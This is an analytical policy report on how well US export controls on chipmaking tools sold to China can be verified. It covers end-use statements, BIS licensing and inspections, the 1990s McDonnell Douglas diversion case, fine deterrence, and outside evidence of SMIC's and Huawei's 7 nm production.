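The serial number and shipping records can show when the etcher arrived, but only the fab's production records are likely to show when it first processed a 7 nm wafer. The stored etcher is the hardest case, because the fab can say it always meant to use the machine for advanced chips, which no country-wide rule forbade in 2021.

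A fab with several years' supply of spare parts can also keep an advanced line running while ordering little from abroad, so a drop in orders does not show that the line has slowed. The committee found that non-American toolmakers sold slightly less to restricted Chinese companies in early 2025 than in 2024, which could mean either that the controls were working or that the companies had already bought what they needed.

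## Why a promise about use is hard to check

An American toolmaker that sells to a fab in China that makes older chips learns what the tool is for mainly from the fab. Officials in Washington usually learn it from the toolmaker, if they learn it at all. A later visit can confirm that the tool reached the right building, but it rarely shows which chips the tool makes.

### From the order to a possible visit

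Suppose a Chinese fab orders an American deposition tool for its 28 nm line. An employee signs an end-use statement that describes the planned work and promises that the fab won't use the tool for advanced chips. The statement may be a lie, or it may be true when signed but become outdated two years later, when the fab's owners decide to develop a 7 nm process. The supplier checks the customer against the Entity List and looks for red flags. If it finds no problems, it may generally rely on the statement.

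Sales that need no licence rely most on the fab's word about how it will use the tool. The supplier ships the tool and keeps the end-use statement in its files, and no official reads it. The government has only an export record, which lists the goods, their value and the recipient but not the node, so officials have less to check than they would for a licensed sale.

If the tool needs a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year puts the average processing time at 62 days. Reviewers can compare the customer's account with intelligence and earlier applications, but they don't always see all the information the government has. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the process in *Export Controls* (2025).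 It found that BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few people at the other departments can open. Energy Department officials said they were not always aware that a report existed. Some reviewers had recommended refusing a licence just to start the dispute procedure, in which every agency gets more information.

Reviewers can also attach conditions to a licence, such as a limit on what the tool may make. Defense officials told GAO that BIS had removed conditions the agencies had already agreed on in seven licences. BIS acknowledged doing so for five, but said that in three of those cases the conditions only repeated assurances the exporter had given.

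BIS can visit the customer before deciding on a licence, but it rarely does. Of the 1,840 end-use checks it completed worldwide in the 2025 fiscal year, 54 took place before shipment. For visits after shipment, its staff use shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports to choose what to check. They can choose a tool that needed no licence, but then they have no licence conditions to check it against.

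The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found in its 2023 annual report that importers could often buy equipment "if they claim it is being used on an older production line" (quoted in Taipei Times, 2023), and that BIS had too little inspection capacity to check such claims. This finding does not prove that a particular fab lied. Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Says Banned Chipmaking Equipment Still Ends Up in China* calls SMIC's 7 nm phone chips perhaps the best example of evasion, but reports that SMIC made them partly with tools it had obtained before the United States blacklisted it.

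BIS has since become much stricter with companies on its Entity List. It says the Biden administration granted them more than 2,100 licences, mostly for SMIC and Huawei, while BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. Unlisted mature fabs are therefore a more important route to American tools, and their promises about use matter more.

### Visits in China

US officials need the Chinese government's consent to visit a company in China. Under a 2004 understanding, they ask China's Ministry of Commerce to arrange each visit, and ministry officials accompany them. The fab knows when the visit will happen and can prepare. In a letter reported in IBS Electronics' *U.S. Lawmakers Push to Close Export Control on Chipmaking Tools*, US lawmakers complained that advance notice and coordination with the authorities make it hard to confirm compliance independently.

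The ministry could also delay visits with little consequence until October 2022, when BIS began to penalise companies it was unable to visit. If BIS cannot complete a check within 60 days of requesting it, it can put the company on its Unverified List. Suppliers may not use licence exceptions for companies on this list, and must get a signed statement from them before shipping goods that don't need a licence. After another 60 days without a check, BIS can move the company to the Entity List.

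The threat seems to have worked. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023) reports that BIS credited the policy for the increase in completed checks. BIS also carried out the threat in 2023, when it put 31 parties in China on the Unverified List for failing to schedule checks in time, as Kurland (2024) told a Senate committee on the agency's behalf.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted the checks after shipment that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong:

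| Fiscal year | Exports | Checks | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | about 19,000 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | about 25,000 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | about 33,000 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | about 10,000 |

The rate for chipmaking tools could be much higher, because the exports include goods of every kind, most of which nobody would want to inspect. The public version of the audit does not give a separate rate for these tools.

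BIS did not always finish the checks it approved. The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks in the table were still open in its case system, and BIS had never carried out 23 of the 99. Those 23 covered goods worth $1.75 million in total, too little to include a new immersion scanner. For most of the other 76, an officer had made the visit, but a specialist in Washington had not yet rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. BIS guidance allows 5 to 10 days for this step, yet half of the 76 had been open for more than a year.

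Because of these delays, BIS did not always act on officers' findings. The findings lead to one of three ratings: favourable, unfavourable (a sign of misuse or diversion) or unverified (the officer could not complete the check). BIS is supposed to put companies with either of the last two ratings on an internal watch list, but in 13 cases it had not, and in five it had not opened a preliminary investigation. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because the case system cannot send reminders. BIS accepted the recommendations but objected that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General replied that these checks are BIS's main way of verifying that buyers use goods as intended.

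### Too few people for the work

A Senate investigation counted 11 export control officers for the whole world, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senate finds Commerce Department's efforts to enact bans and sanction inadequate*. They work from seven overseas locations, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. BIS says its export control officers conducted about 88 percent of its checks in the 2025 fiscal year. If there were still 11, each averaged almost 150 visits that year, or about three a week, to companies trading in anything from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment.

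GAO found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but more than half of the new ones went to an office that protects US communications and information technology from foreign adversaries. The division that reviews licence applications gained one position, from 217 to 218, while the number of applications it processed rose by 53 percent between 2013 and 2023. Enforcement positions rose by 44 percent, and the number of end-use checks by 46 percent. BIS last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016, and GAO concluded that without a new one the agency cannot determine how many people it needs. BIS reports a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff in 2026.

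More officers could visit more fabs, but they would still see little of what the tools do.

### What a visitor to a fab can see

An officer who visits the fab can find the deposition tool and check its serial number against the shipping papers. If the fab has resold the tool, moved it to another site or left it in its crate, the officer has a good chance of finding out.

The officer is much less likely to learn which chips the tool makes. Wafers for 28 nm and 7 nm chips can be the same size and travel in the same kind of sealed pod, and their finest features are too small to see through an ordinary microscope. The recipe is in the tool's software. A fab that alternates between the two processes can run only 28 nm wafers on the day of the visit, and a fab that makes only 28 nm chips can change its plans the next month. A favourable rating therefore means the officer found the tool where it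 should be and saw no sign of misuse that day.

Someone with the fab's production records, or with a sample wafer and an electron microscope, could find out much more about how the equipment is used. But the fab would have to agree, and the person checking would need to know how chips are made.

### The McDonnell Douglas machine tools

GAO's *Export Controls* (1996) reconstructs a 1990s case from government files that already showed the difference between checking a machine's location and checking its use. McDonnell Douglas, an American aircraft maker, had agreed to build 40 airliners in China with CATIC, a state company that bought equipment for both military and commercial aviation. In 1994 it sold CATIC used machine tools from a plant in Columbus, Ohio, where they had made parts for the B-1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile. CATIC was to use them only for airliner parts, at a new machining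 centre in Beijing.

The centre did not exist yet, so the Commerce Department made no visit before granting the licences. Defense officials doubted that the project needed so many machines, and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought their capacity exceeded what 40 airliners required. That summer the press reported that China would build only 20. McDonnell Douglas assured the Defense Department that it had a firm contract for 40, although it had agreed in principle with CATIC in May to change the deal. The company also had a reason to please CATIC, which had written that the sale of the machines, worth about $5 million, would have "a big influence" on the airliner programme, reportedly worth about $1 billion.

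The Commerce Department granted the licences on 14 September 1994 with 14 conditions. CATIC had to store the machines in one place until the centre was ready, and McDonnell Douglas had to inspect them and report every quarter once they were installed. Some machines needed password protection, and all needed meters to record running time. Some officials had objected that a meter could show how long a machine ran but not what it made. Another official had pointed out that McDonnell Douglas's staff could tell when a part was not for the airliners, but not whether it was for a weapon. The day before the approval, the US embassy in Beijing reported that CATIC had given a written assurance about how the machines would be used but had not decided where to build the centre. Defense officials said they never received the cable.

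On 24 March 1995, McDonnell Douglas took an inventory, as the licences required, and found six of the machines at the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which made fighter aircraft and cruise missiles as well as motorcycles. The rest were at two sites in Tianjin. Nanchang had partly installed one machine, a large press for shaping sheet metal, in a building designed for it. US embassy officials did not verify this on site because the Chinese government objected to such checks. McDonnell Douglas reported the findings and applied for permission to leave the six machines at Nanchang for civilian work, but the Commerce Department refused. By August 1996 all six were at an approved aircraft factory in Shanghai, and Nanchang had not used any of them.

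The legal case took longer. Commerce's enforcement office opened an investigation only in November 1995, after the Defense Department asked for one. Its report found that three Chinese companies had "knowingly violated" the rules, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Firms Diverted U.S. Machine Tools, Commerce Department Finds*. A grand jury indicted McDonnell Douglas and CATIC in 1999. The outcomes were modest:

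- TAL Industries, an American subsidiary of CATIC, pleaded no contest to making false statements in connection with a licence application, and paid a criminal fine of $1 million, according to the Justice Department.
- The Chinese companies and their American affiliates paid a civil penalty of $1.32 million and lost their US export privileges for a time.
- McDonnell Douglas paid $2.12 million in November 2001, the maximum for the alleged violations, as the Commerce Department (2001) announced. Commerce alleged that it had made false statements about the machines' use and user.

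The Justice Department dropped its criminal charges against McDonnell Douglas. Boeing (2001), which by then owned the company, said that the fine rested only on strict liability for what others had done, and that McDonnell Douglas itself had discovered and reported the diversion.

Officials at the time took the prompt discovery as proof that the conditions worked. The conditions did work for detecting a change of location, because the supplier knew where each machine should be and had to check in person. But if CATIC had built the centre in Beijing and made fighter parts there, the supplier doing the same inventory would have found every machine in its place.

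### Proving what a supplier knew

McDonnell Douglas was liable because it held the licences, regardless of what it knew about CATIC's plans. Liability for sales to companies on the Entity List works similarly, which is why Applied Materials had to pay even though BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the law. Kharon found that almost all of BIS's chip-related penalties in early 2026 involved shipments to SMIC, so BIS could base those cases on who the customer was.

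Section 744.23 makes BIS's task harder because a supplier breaks no rule by sending a basic etcher to an advanced fab that it honestly mistook for a mature one. BIS would have to prove that the supplier knew the fab was advanced or deliberately avoided finding out. The Congressional Research Service notes that this standard limits companies' liability for the end use of their exports.

A signed end-use statement supports the supplier's defence. It also weakens the rule that a supplier needs a licence when it doesn't know a fab's node, because the supplier can say the customer told it the node. To overcome that claim, investigators need evidence such as an internal email or a red flag that the supplier ignored.

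Service work can provide evidence of what a supplier knew. In ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, an interview from 2023, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis imagined a fab asking Applied Materials for help with a 36 nm copper line. He said that TSMC's 7 nm process uses such lines and no 14 nm process does, so the engineers should be able to tell what the fab was making. The analyst Doug O'Laughlin replied that Chinese service staff might handle the request, and that he did not know how much they shared with the rest of the company. Patel also allowed that the supplier might not know. Neither described an actual request. Because service requests come after delivery, they would mostly be evidence of what a supplier knew when it sent the next tool or spare part.

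In a criminal case, prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the supplier broke the rules wilfully, which is difficult if its staff can plausibly say they believed the customer.

### What suppliers stand to lose by asking

The supplier is paid for the tool whether or not the fab keeps its promise. Fabs in China are also major customers, and they accounted for a third of ASML's system sales in 2025. State-owned companies provided 69 percent of the large toolmakers' combined Chinese revenue in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. A supplier that questions one of these customers too closely may risk business with several others.

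A toolmaker that questions a buyer's plans can also lose the sale to a competitor. *Tech War or Phony War?* (Fuller 2023) gives figures for etching equipment sales in the first ten months of 2022. Lam Research made 49 percent of the sales to Hua Hong, and the Chinese toolmaker AMEC made 29 percent. At GTA, a Chinese fab focused on older chips, Chinese suppliers made almost 87 percent of sales. Much of the Chinese suppliers' growth came from government support for domestic tools, but that growth means a fab making older chips can increasingly buy etchers from suppliers that don't ask about advanced chips.

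The companies say that they take the rules seriously. For GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, published in December 2024, auditors interviewed four companies, two industry associations and an outside lawyer, and analysed 145 public comments. Companies reported that they had:

- screened end users more thoroughly and built new compliance systems;
- hired outside lawyers;
- reported possible violations to BIS themselves;
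- stopped dealing with some customers that they thought might worry BIS.

They also complained that two engineers could read the same part of a rule in completely different ways, and that foreign competitors faced looser controls. BIS officials said companies were generally complying, in that they submitted licence applications in line with the rules. This is little evidence of compliance for tools that need no licence, because suppliers submit nothing for them. GAO did not assess whether the rules achieve their aims.

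### When a fine is enough to deter

Suppose a supplier is considering a sale that it knows would be illegal. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the sale or $374,474 per violation, whichever is greater, as the Bureau of Industry and Security states in a charging letter. For most complete tools, twice the value is the higher figure. If the sale is worth V and the profit margin is m, the supplier gains mV. If the chance that BIS catches and fines it is p, the expected fine is p × 2V. The fine outweighs the profit only if

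p × 2V > mV, or p > m/2.

For a $5 million etcher with an assumed margin of 50 percent, the supplier gains $2.5 million and risks a fine of $10 million. The fine alone deters if the chance of being caught is above 25 percent. This is the best case for BIS, because it assumes the maximum fine and immediate payment. Applied Materials did pay the maximum, but almost five years after the first of the shipments. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a fine paid after five years weighs only about 62 percent as much as one paid at once, which gives:

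| Fine | Chance of being caught needed to deter, at a 50% margin |
|---|---|
| Maximum, paid at once | 25% |
| Maximum, paid after five years | 40% |
| Half the maximum, paid at once | 50% |
| Half the maximum, paid after five years | 81% |

The law was weaker in the McDonnell Douglas case. The company's maximum fine was less than half the value of the machines, so at a 50 percent margin it would have profited even if it was certain to be caught. Today's rules are harsher on small sales than on large ones, relative to the value of the sale. A $50,000 spare part with the same margin earns $25,000 but can bring a fine of $374,474, so a chance of detection of about 7 percent is enough to cancel the expected profit.

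Nobody knows the real chance of being caught. It is higher than the one in 10,000 figure for end-use checks, because investigators also use tips, company records and voluntary disclosures. It also rises with each illegal sale. If a company keeps good records, one discovery can lead investigators to every earlier sale, so a supplier that has made 50 illegal sales could be fined for all of them at once. But for a single licence-free etcher in a fab with a signed statement, 25 percent seems far too high an estimate of the chance of being caught.

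The sum leaves out penalties that could matter more than fines. BIS can ban a company from exporting, which could ruin a toolmaker with most of its customers abroad. But BIS suspended the ban it imposed on Applied Materials, and it might hesitate to enforce one against a company whose machines American fabs also need. Individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years for an export violation, and BIS investigations led to 65 criminal convictions, across all kinds of goods, in the 2025 fiscal year. An employee who would get little of the profit from an illegal sale has good reason to fear prison if prosecutors can prove intent.

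All of this applies to suppliers that knowingly break the rules. When a fab deceives its supplier, only the fab is liable, and a Chinese fab with no property in the United States can ignore an American fine. BIS can put the fab on the Entity List and cut off its tools, parts and service. But BIS can list a fab for making advanced chips even if the fab has kept every promise about its American machines, so a fab that has already decided to make advanced chips has little more to lose by breaking those promises.

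## What can be seen from outside, and how much diversion it shows

Most of the public evidence about China's advanced chips comes from people who have never been inside the fabs. They take phones apart, study satellite images, add up trade figures and talk to people in the industry. They have learned a lot about what China can make, but much less about how each fab got its tools or whether it broke a promise about how it would use them.

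### Taking a chip apart

On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone, and industry rumour held that its main processor came from a Chinese fab. TechInsights opened one of the phones and found a 107 mm² die with features that pointed to SMIC. Its analysts measured the spacing of the gates, the fins and the lowest metal wires. The dimensions were finer than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but coarser than those of 5 nm chips, so the analysts concluded that the chip was made with a 7 nm process. James explained in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that SMIC had used multi-patterning, as TSMC and Intel had done earlier for 7 nm chips.

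A teardown is strong evidence that a company can make working chips at a given node. Analysts can sometimes also work out the patterning steps, as they later did for SMIC's N+3 process. But a finished chip carries no record of which company built the etcher, when the fab bought it or what the fab said it was for. Taking apart one phone also cannot show how many chips the fab makes.

TechInsights had its first results in about a day, but SMIC had been working on the process since at least early 2020, according to CSIS. TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process* reports that chips made with an earlier version were found in a bitcoin miner. CSIS says those chips were first sold by July 2022, and possibly as early as July 2021. Analysts also need to obtain a chip before they can examine it. Anyone can buy a phone, but a processor that goes straight into a Chinese data centre may take much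 longer to reach a foreign laboratory.

### Satellite images of fabs

Satellite images can reveal a fab years before it sells a chip. In May 2025 the Financial Times compared images from 2022 and 2025 of three sites in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. The images showed large factories in a matching style on land where building had begun in 2022. The newspaper reported that Huawei was behind all three and was building a production line for advanced chips at one of them. The images alone could not have established Huawei's role. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* attributes that claim to people familiar with the matter and visits near the sites.

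The identification may also have been wrong. DIGITIMES reported, citing its sources, that the fab described as Huawei's probably belonged to SwaySure. That would change the fab's purpose, since SwaySure makes memory chips.

Satellite images cannot establish which node a fab runs, because a 28 nm fab and a 14 nm fab can look the same from above. A link between two buildings, like SMIC's wafer bridge, shows only that wafers could cross. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told Congress that new SMIC sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin were publicly described as 28 nm projects but that evidence suggested production at much smaller nodes. McGuire does not say what the evidence was.

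### Trade statistics and company accounts

Customs statistics appear within weeks and record the type of goods, their value and the country they came from. They make a rush to buy easy to see. Fuller pointed to a surge in foreign equipment orders in the third quarter of 2023, before the Dutch and Japanese controls took full effect, as a sign that Chinese tools could not yet replace many foreign ones.

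The statistics do not include the tool's model or the buyer's node. They can also hide a tool's connection to the United States. CSIS notes that American companies built much of their equipment in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, so an American company's etcher may appear in the Chinese figures as an import from Malaysia.

Toolmakers publish their revenue from China but generally not what each customer bought. The House Select Committee on the CCP needed an 11-month investigation to get that information from five of them. Early in the investigation, the committee publicly criticised Lam for failing to disclose its Chinese sales (*Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research*, 2025).

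Advanced production is hard to see in chipmakers' accounts because it is a small part of the totals they report. SMIC's monthly capacity in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about 1.097 million 8-inch (200 mm) wafers, according to AnySilicon. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so this is about 488,000 of the larger wafers. If SMIC made 20,000 advanced wafers a month, that would be about 4 percent of its capacity. It could double that output by converting existing lines with hardly any change in the total.

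Chipmakers can also buy equipment well before they use it, so a scanner counted in the import figures may be in storage. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, told investors that the company had bought some key equipment early and might not yet have the machines to go with it. Some of the equipment might therefore not form production lines in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*.

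### Tenders and job notices

Some Chinese fabs buy equipment through public tenders. The brokerage Huatai used tender results to estimate that Chinese toolmakers had won almost half of all orders in the first eight months of 2023. Fuller obtained the report and found that it counted every machine equally, regardless of value. It also covered few companies. SMIC appeared only through a fab in Shaoxing with very old technology, and the memory maker CXMT did not appear.

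Among the more advanced fabs, Huatai recorded only two purchases of Chinese tools, both for Fab 6, the Hua Hong plant that Reuters' sources later linked to 7 nm chips. Two machines are little evidence of what the plant was making. Fuller wrote in 2023 that the plant had 28 nm to 14 nm technology, while its owner's website lists only 28 and 22 nm. If it was already producing 14 nm chips then, it counted as an advanced fab under US rules more than two years before the Commerce Department's letters.

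Job notices offer similar clues. A company that says its fab makes only 28 nm chips but advertises for engineers with FinFET experience may be planning to make more advanced chips, or it may only be doing research. Companies write these notices themselves, and one that wants to hide its plans can recruit privately.

### People with inside knowledge

In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that SMIC had used equipment from Applied Materials and Lam Research to make Huawei's 7 nm chip. The article, *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* (Koc and Hawkins, 2024), relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. The previous October, Bloomberg had reported the use of ASML equipment. SMIC, Huawei and Lam did not respond to the reporters, and Applied Materials and BIS declined to comment.

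The use of American tools was not very surprising. Industry experts had told CSIS in 2023 that China's toolmakers together could supply less than 10 percent of the types of advanced equipment a 7 nm fab needs. CSIS concluded that SMIC was clearly using American technology, but it was less obvious whether anyone had broken US law.

People inside the industry can be the earliest source, and of the sources covered here, only they might describe how a fab uses a particular tool. In November 2025, four months before the Reuters report, McGuire told Congress that Hua Hong's Huali business was developing a 7 nm process. But outsiders can rarely check what unnamed people say, and some of those people have an interest in the outcome. An employee of an American toolmaker, for example, may want to draw attention to a foreign rival's sales. Someone who installed an etcher in 2021 may also not know which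 chips it is used to make in 2026.

### Where the tools could have come from

The teardown and the Bloomberg report together establish that SMIC made a 7 nm chip, very probably with American tools. Neither shows that SMIC diverted anything. A tool on an advanced line could have any of these histories:

| How the fab got the tool | Did its use for advanced chips break US rules? | Evidence that would settle it |
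|---|---|---|
| Bought it for advanced chips before the rules applied | No | Delivery date and record of the first advanced wafers |
| Bought it under a licence | Not if the licence allowed that use | The licence and its conditions |
| Bought it through a gap in the rules | No | Place of manufacture, buyer and the rules on the day of sale |
| Bought it for older chips, then switched it | Yes, if US rules cover the tool and the fab had no licence for the change | The fab's original statement and its production records |
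| Bought it from a Chinese maker | Generally not | Maker, model and any controlled foreign parts |

Some of the gaps were large. In October 2024 Patel and colleagues described an etch chamber that Lam could not ship to China from its American factories. Lam could legally sell the same chamber from Malaysia to an advanced Chinese fab, even one on the Entity List, if no Americans took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. BIS extended its rules to many such sales two months later. Patel and colleagues also reported that when BIS changed how it calculated half-pitch in 2023, CXMT's existing memory process no longer fell within the restricted range.

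Chinese tools add a further complication because they make up about 35 percent of the equipment installed in Chinese fabs, according to *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean technology newspaper. One production line can contain tools with all five histories.

The evidence that would distinguish them is split among the toolmakers, which have the serial numbers and delivery dates, BIS, which has the licences, and the fab, which has the production records. None of the outside methods routinely provides this evidence.

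Some of Koc and Hawkins's sources said that SMIC obtained the American machines used to make the Mate 60 Pro's chip before the October 2022 controls. That makes a breach of those controls less likely, but it does not rule out an earlier breach. SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020, so an American tool delivered in 2021 needed a licence. Applied Materials' implanters reached SMIC without licences in this period. Only the delivery and licence records for the tools on the 7 nm line could show whether those tools did too.

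### How much equipment China buys

The best public figures come from an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. Chinese buyers spent $38 billion on equipment and services from Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam and Tokyo Electron in 2024. That was 66 percent more than in 2022 and made up 39 percent of the five companies' revenue. China's share was highest at Tokyo Electron, at 44 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

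The figures come from the companies' own records, so they are more reliable than estimates based on tenders. However, the companies' financial years do not match, and the total appears to include foreign-owned fabs in China. It also leaves out smaller suppliers outside the five companies, which together have 80 to 85 percent of the world market.

Lithography purchases grew fastest. China bought 26 percent of the immersion scanners that ASML sold in 2022, 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. McGuire puts the 2024 purchases at 90 machines, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. After the Dutch government restricted the best models, Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero, while orders for the less accurate NXT:1980i nearly tripled. The buyers said these machines were for older chips. The committee wrote that the buyers could be diverting some of them to advanced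 chips, but gave no example of a fab doing so.

The committee did not look for illegal sales or accuse any toolmaker of making them. Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025) described the $38 billion as having been spent "without breaking the law", but the committee had made no finding on whether the sales were legal.

All five toolmakers told the committee that they complied with export rules or had adequate procedures for doing so. Some said that customers elsewhere cut spending in 2023, so they shipped delayed orders from 2021 and 2022 to China instead. That would explain part of the jump without any stockpiling or evasion. In response to the claim that its immersion scanners could make 3 to 5 nm chips, ASML said this would require advanced deposition and etching equipment, and that yields would probably be too low to make economic sense. Mark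 Dougherty, who heads Tokyo Electron's American business, told Reuters that the industry's Chinese sales had begun to fall in 2025, partly because of new rules.

About $5 billion of the 2024 sales went to companies that were on a US restriction list at the time. ASML made $2.98 billion of these sales, Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion and the three American companies together $786 million. These sales were not necessarily illegal, because the committee counted companies on any of three lists, one of which restricts only investment, and most sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron did not need a US licence.

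### How many advanced wafers China makes

Tom's Hardware brings together three estimates of advanced production, which differ by a factor of more than two:

| Estimate | Wafers a month | What it covers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei, February 2026 | Under 20,000 | 7 nm and 5 nm-class chips, all of China | Unnamed sources |
| UBS, for 2025 | 30,000–50,000 | Several "advanced" fabs | Discussions with industry |
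| SemiAnalysis, for 2025 | About 50,000 | SMIC's advanced nodes | Model of SMIC's fabs |

Some of the spread in the estimates comes from definitions. Tom's Hardware takes the UBS figure to include 28 and 22 nm chips. If so, 7 nm production would be considerably smaller. UBS also refers to "capacity expansion", which could mean total capacity or the amount added in a year. SemiAnalysis's "advanced" nodes may include 14 nm.

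Chip size allows a rough check on how many wafers Huawei's phones need. A 300 mm wafer fits about 600 dies the size of the Mate 60 Pro's processor. If half of them work, each wafer yields 300. Analysts quoted by CSIS expected Huawei to sell 60 million phones in 2024, most or all with SMIC processors. That many phones would need 200,000 wafers a year, or about 17,000 a month.

AI processors add fewer wafers than one might expect. The US government estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while one private analysis estimated 800,000, partly because of stockpiled components. Huawei aims to make 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). A wafer holds about 80 dies of 665 mm², the larger of the two Ascend sizes. If a third of them are usable, the target would require about 5,000 wafers a month.

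Together, the phones and AI processors would need about 22,000 wafers a month, close to Nikkei's figure. But this sum combines a forecast for 2024 with a target for 2026, and both yields are assumptions. If the yields were half as high, the same chips would need 44,000 wafers a month, close to SemiAnalysis's figure. Uncertainty about yield alone could therefore explain most of the disagreement.

### Misuse or loose licensing

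Patel and colleagues think Chinese companies are evading the controls on a large scale. They estimated that fabs linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, after spending almost nothing in 2022. They believe the United States should assume it cannot control how a tool is used once it reaches China, and should treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable.

The most direct support comes from Fuller, who interviewed people in the industry. He wrote that SMIC had ordered equipment for its older fabs that could only plausibly be used in its advanced Shanghai fab, and that it had obtained spare parts for Shanghai through other vendors, some of which were probably its own subsidiaries. If this is accurate, SMIC was diverting tools and was probably breaking the terms of its licences. But Fuller named no machines, published no documents and did not indicate how many tools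 were involved.

The $7.3 billion is weaker evidence of misuse, because many of the Huawei-linked companies were not on the Entity List and could lawfully buy much of this equipment. Between 2023 and 2024, for example, Lam's sales to companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million, while its sales to the wider group of companies that had been restricted by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee suspected that some business had moved to substitutes for the restricted companies.

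Fuller himself put most of the blame on licensing, and called SMIC's Mate 60 Pro chip "a direct result" of it. Government records support the general point. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved nearly $42 billion of exports to SMIC. That is about five times SMIC's capital spending for all of 2025, which TrendForce puts at $8.1 billion, so SMIC cannot have bought more than a fraction of the approved exports in that time. The committee also obtained the results of 262 license applications that two toolmakers made for SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 149 and denied 27, and the rest were pending or had been returned without a decision.

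The approvals of 2020 and 2021 explain the phone chip better than the loose licensing that Fuller describes in the year after October 2022. He also reports that American sales fell for almost three quarters and recovered only in the third quarter of 2023. Tools sold in that recovery came too late for a phone that went on sale that August. CSIS's sources also said that BIS refused nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced facilities after August 2021.

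Loose licensing is the better-documented explanation because the evidence for it comes from licence records, while the evidence for misuse comes mainly from interviews, ownership links and the location of buildings. Both explanations can apply to the same tool, for example if BIS licensed an etcher too readily for a 28 nm line and SMIC then used it to make 7 nm chips.

### How large diversion could be

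China did not need to obtain scanners illegally to make the advanced logic chips that outsiders know about. At the earlier rough rate of 83 immersion scanners for 100,000 wafers a month, even SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 wafers a month would take about 42 scanners. China bought more than twice that many in 2024 alone. But fabs may have bought some of the scanners for older chips and switched them to advanced ones later, so anywhere from none to all of the 42 could have been diverted.

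This gives a rough ceiling. Forty-two scanners would be 12 percent of the roughly 350 immersion scanners in Chinese fabs. If breakdowns and extra exposures doubled the number needed, the share would be about a quarter. Most of the scanners are probably making older logic chips or memory. Some of that memory may be advanced enough to count, so the ceiling applies only to logic. Nobody has published a comparable count by fab of etchers or deposition tools, which are the tools a mature fab can most easily buy without a licence.

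No public evidence supports an estimate of diversion in dollars. The $126 million of equipment in the Applied Materials case is about 0.3 percent of what China bought from the five toolmakers in 2024. That case concerned sales to a company on the Entity List, not equipment moved from older to advanced chips.

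## Monitoring through the companies that make and service the machines

Officials rarely get inside a Chinese fab, but toolmakers' engineers go there often. A government could ask the toolmakers to watch for fabs that switch from older chips to advanced ones. It could instead forbid them to service the tools. The tools would then wear out, but the toolmakers would learn much less about what the fabs were doing.

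### What the makers can see

ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at fabs to calibrate tools, replace parts and prevent breakdowns, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Applied Materials sells most of its tools with a service contract, including in China, Dylan Patel told ChinaTalk in 2023. Someone who works in a fab for months may notice a new process, an odd repair request or a missing machine.

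A repair visit can also reveal something the customer wanted to hide. According to an unconfirmed story reported by Wccftech, engineers damaged a DUV machine while reverse-engineering it and called ASML for help, and ASML then discovered what they had been trying to do.

Makers can also get data from the tools, but how much depends on the contract. Cymer, now part of ASML, makes lasers for DUV scanners. In 2008 its service programme included round-the-clock remote monitoring, and customers had enrolled just over 900 of Cymer's 3,300 installed light sources, about 27 percent (Laser Focus World, *Cymer's OnPulse LaserLife Program covers 900 installed lithography light sources*, 2008). Cymer (2015) announced a later product that records the laser's behaviour for each field, the area of wafer covered by a single exposure.

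These records are mainly for the chipmakers' own use. An abstract published by the optics society SPIE says that most chipmakers make good use of light-source data, but it doesn't say how much they share. Cymer also said that its customers' costs rise directly with wafer production, so it presumably needs at least a rough count of laser pulses to bill them.

Scanner makers see less of what the fab prints. Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, which carries a Bloomberg report from May 2024, notes that ASML says it can't access its customers' proprietary data. Some customers, such as TSMC, also do part of the routine maintenance themselves. Contracts differ, but the makers and the fab probably divide the information roughly like this:

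| Information | Who normally has it | Possible sign of 7 nm production |
|---|---|---|
| Model, options and original address of a tool | Maker | Better overlay than 28 nm chips need |
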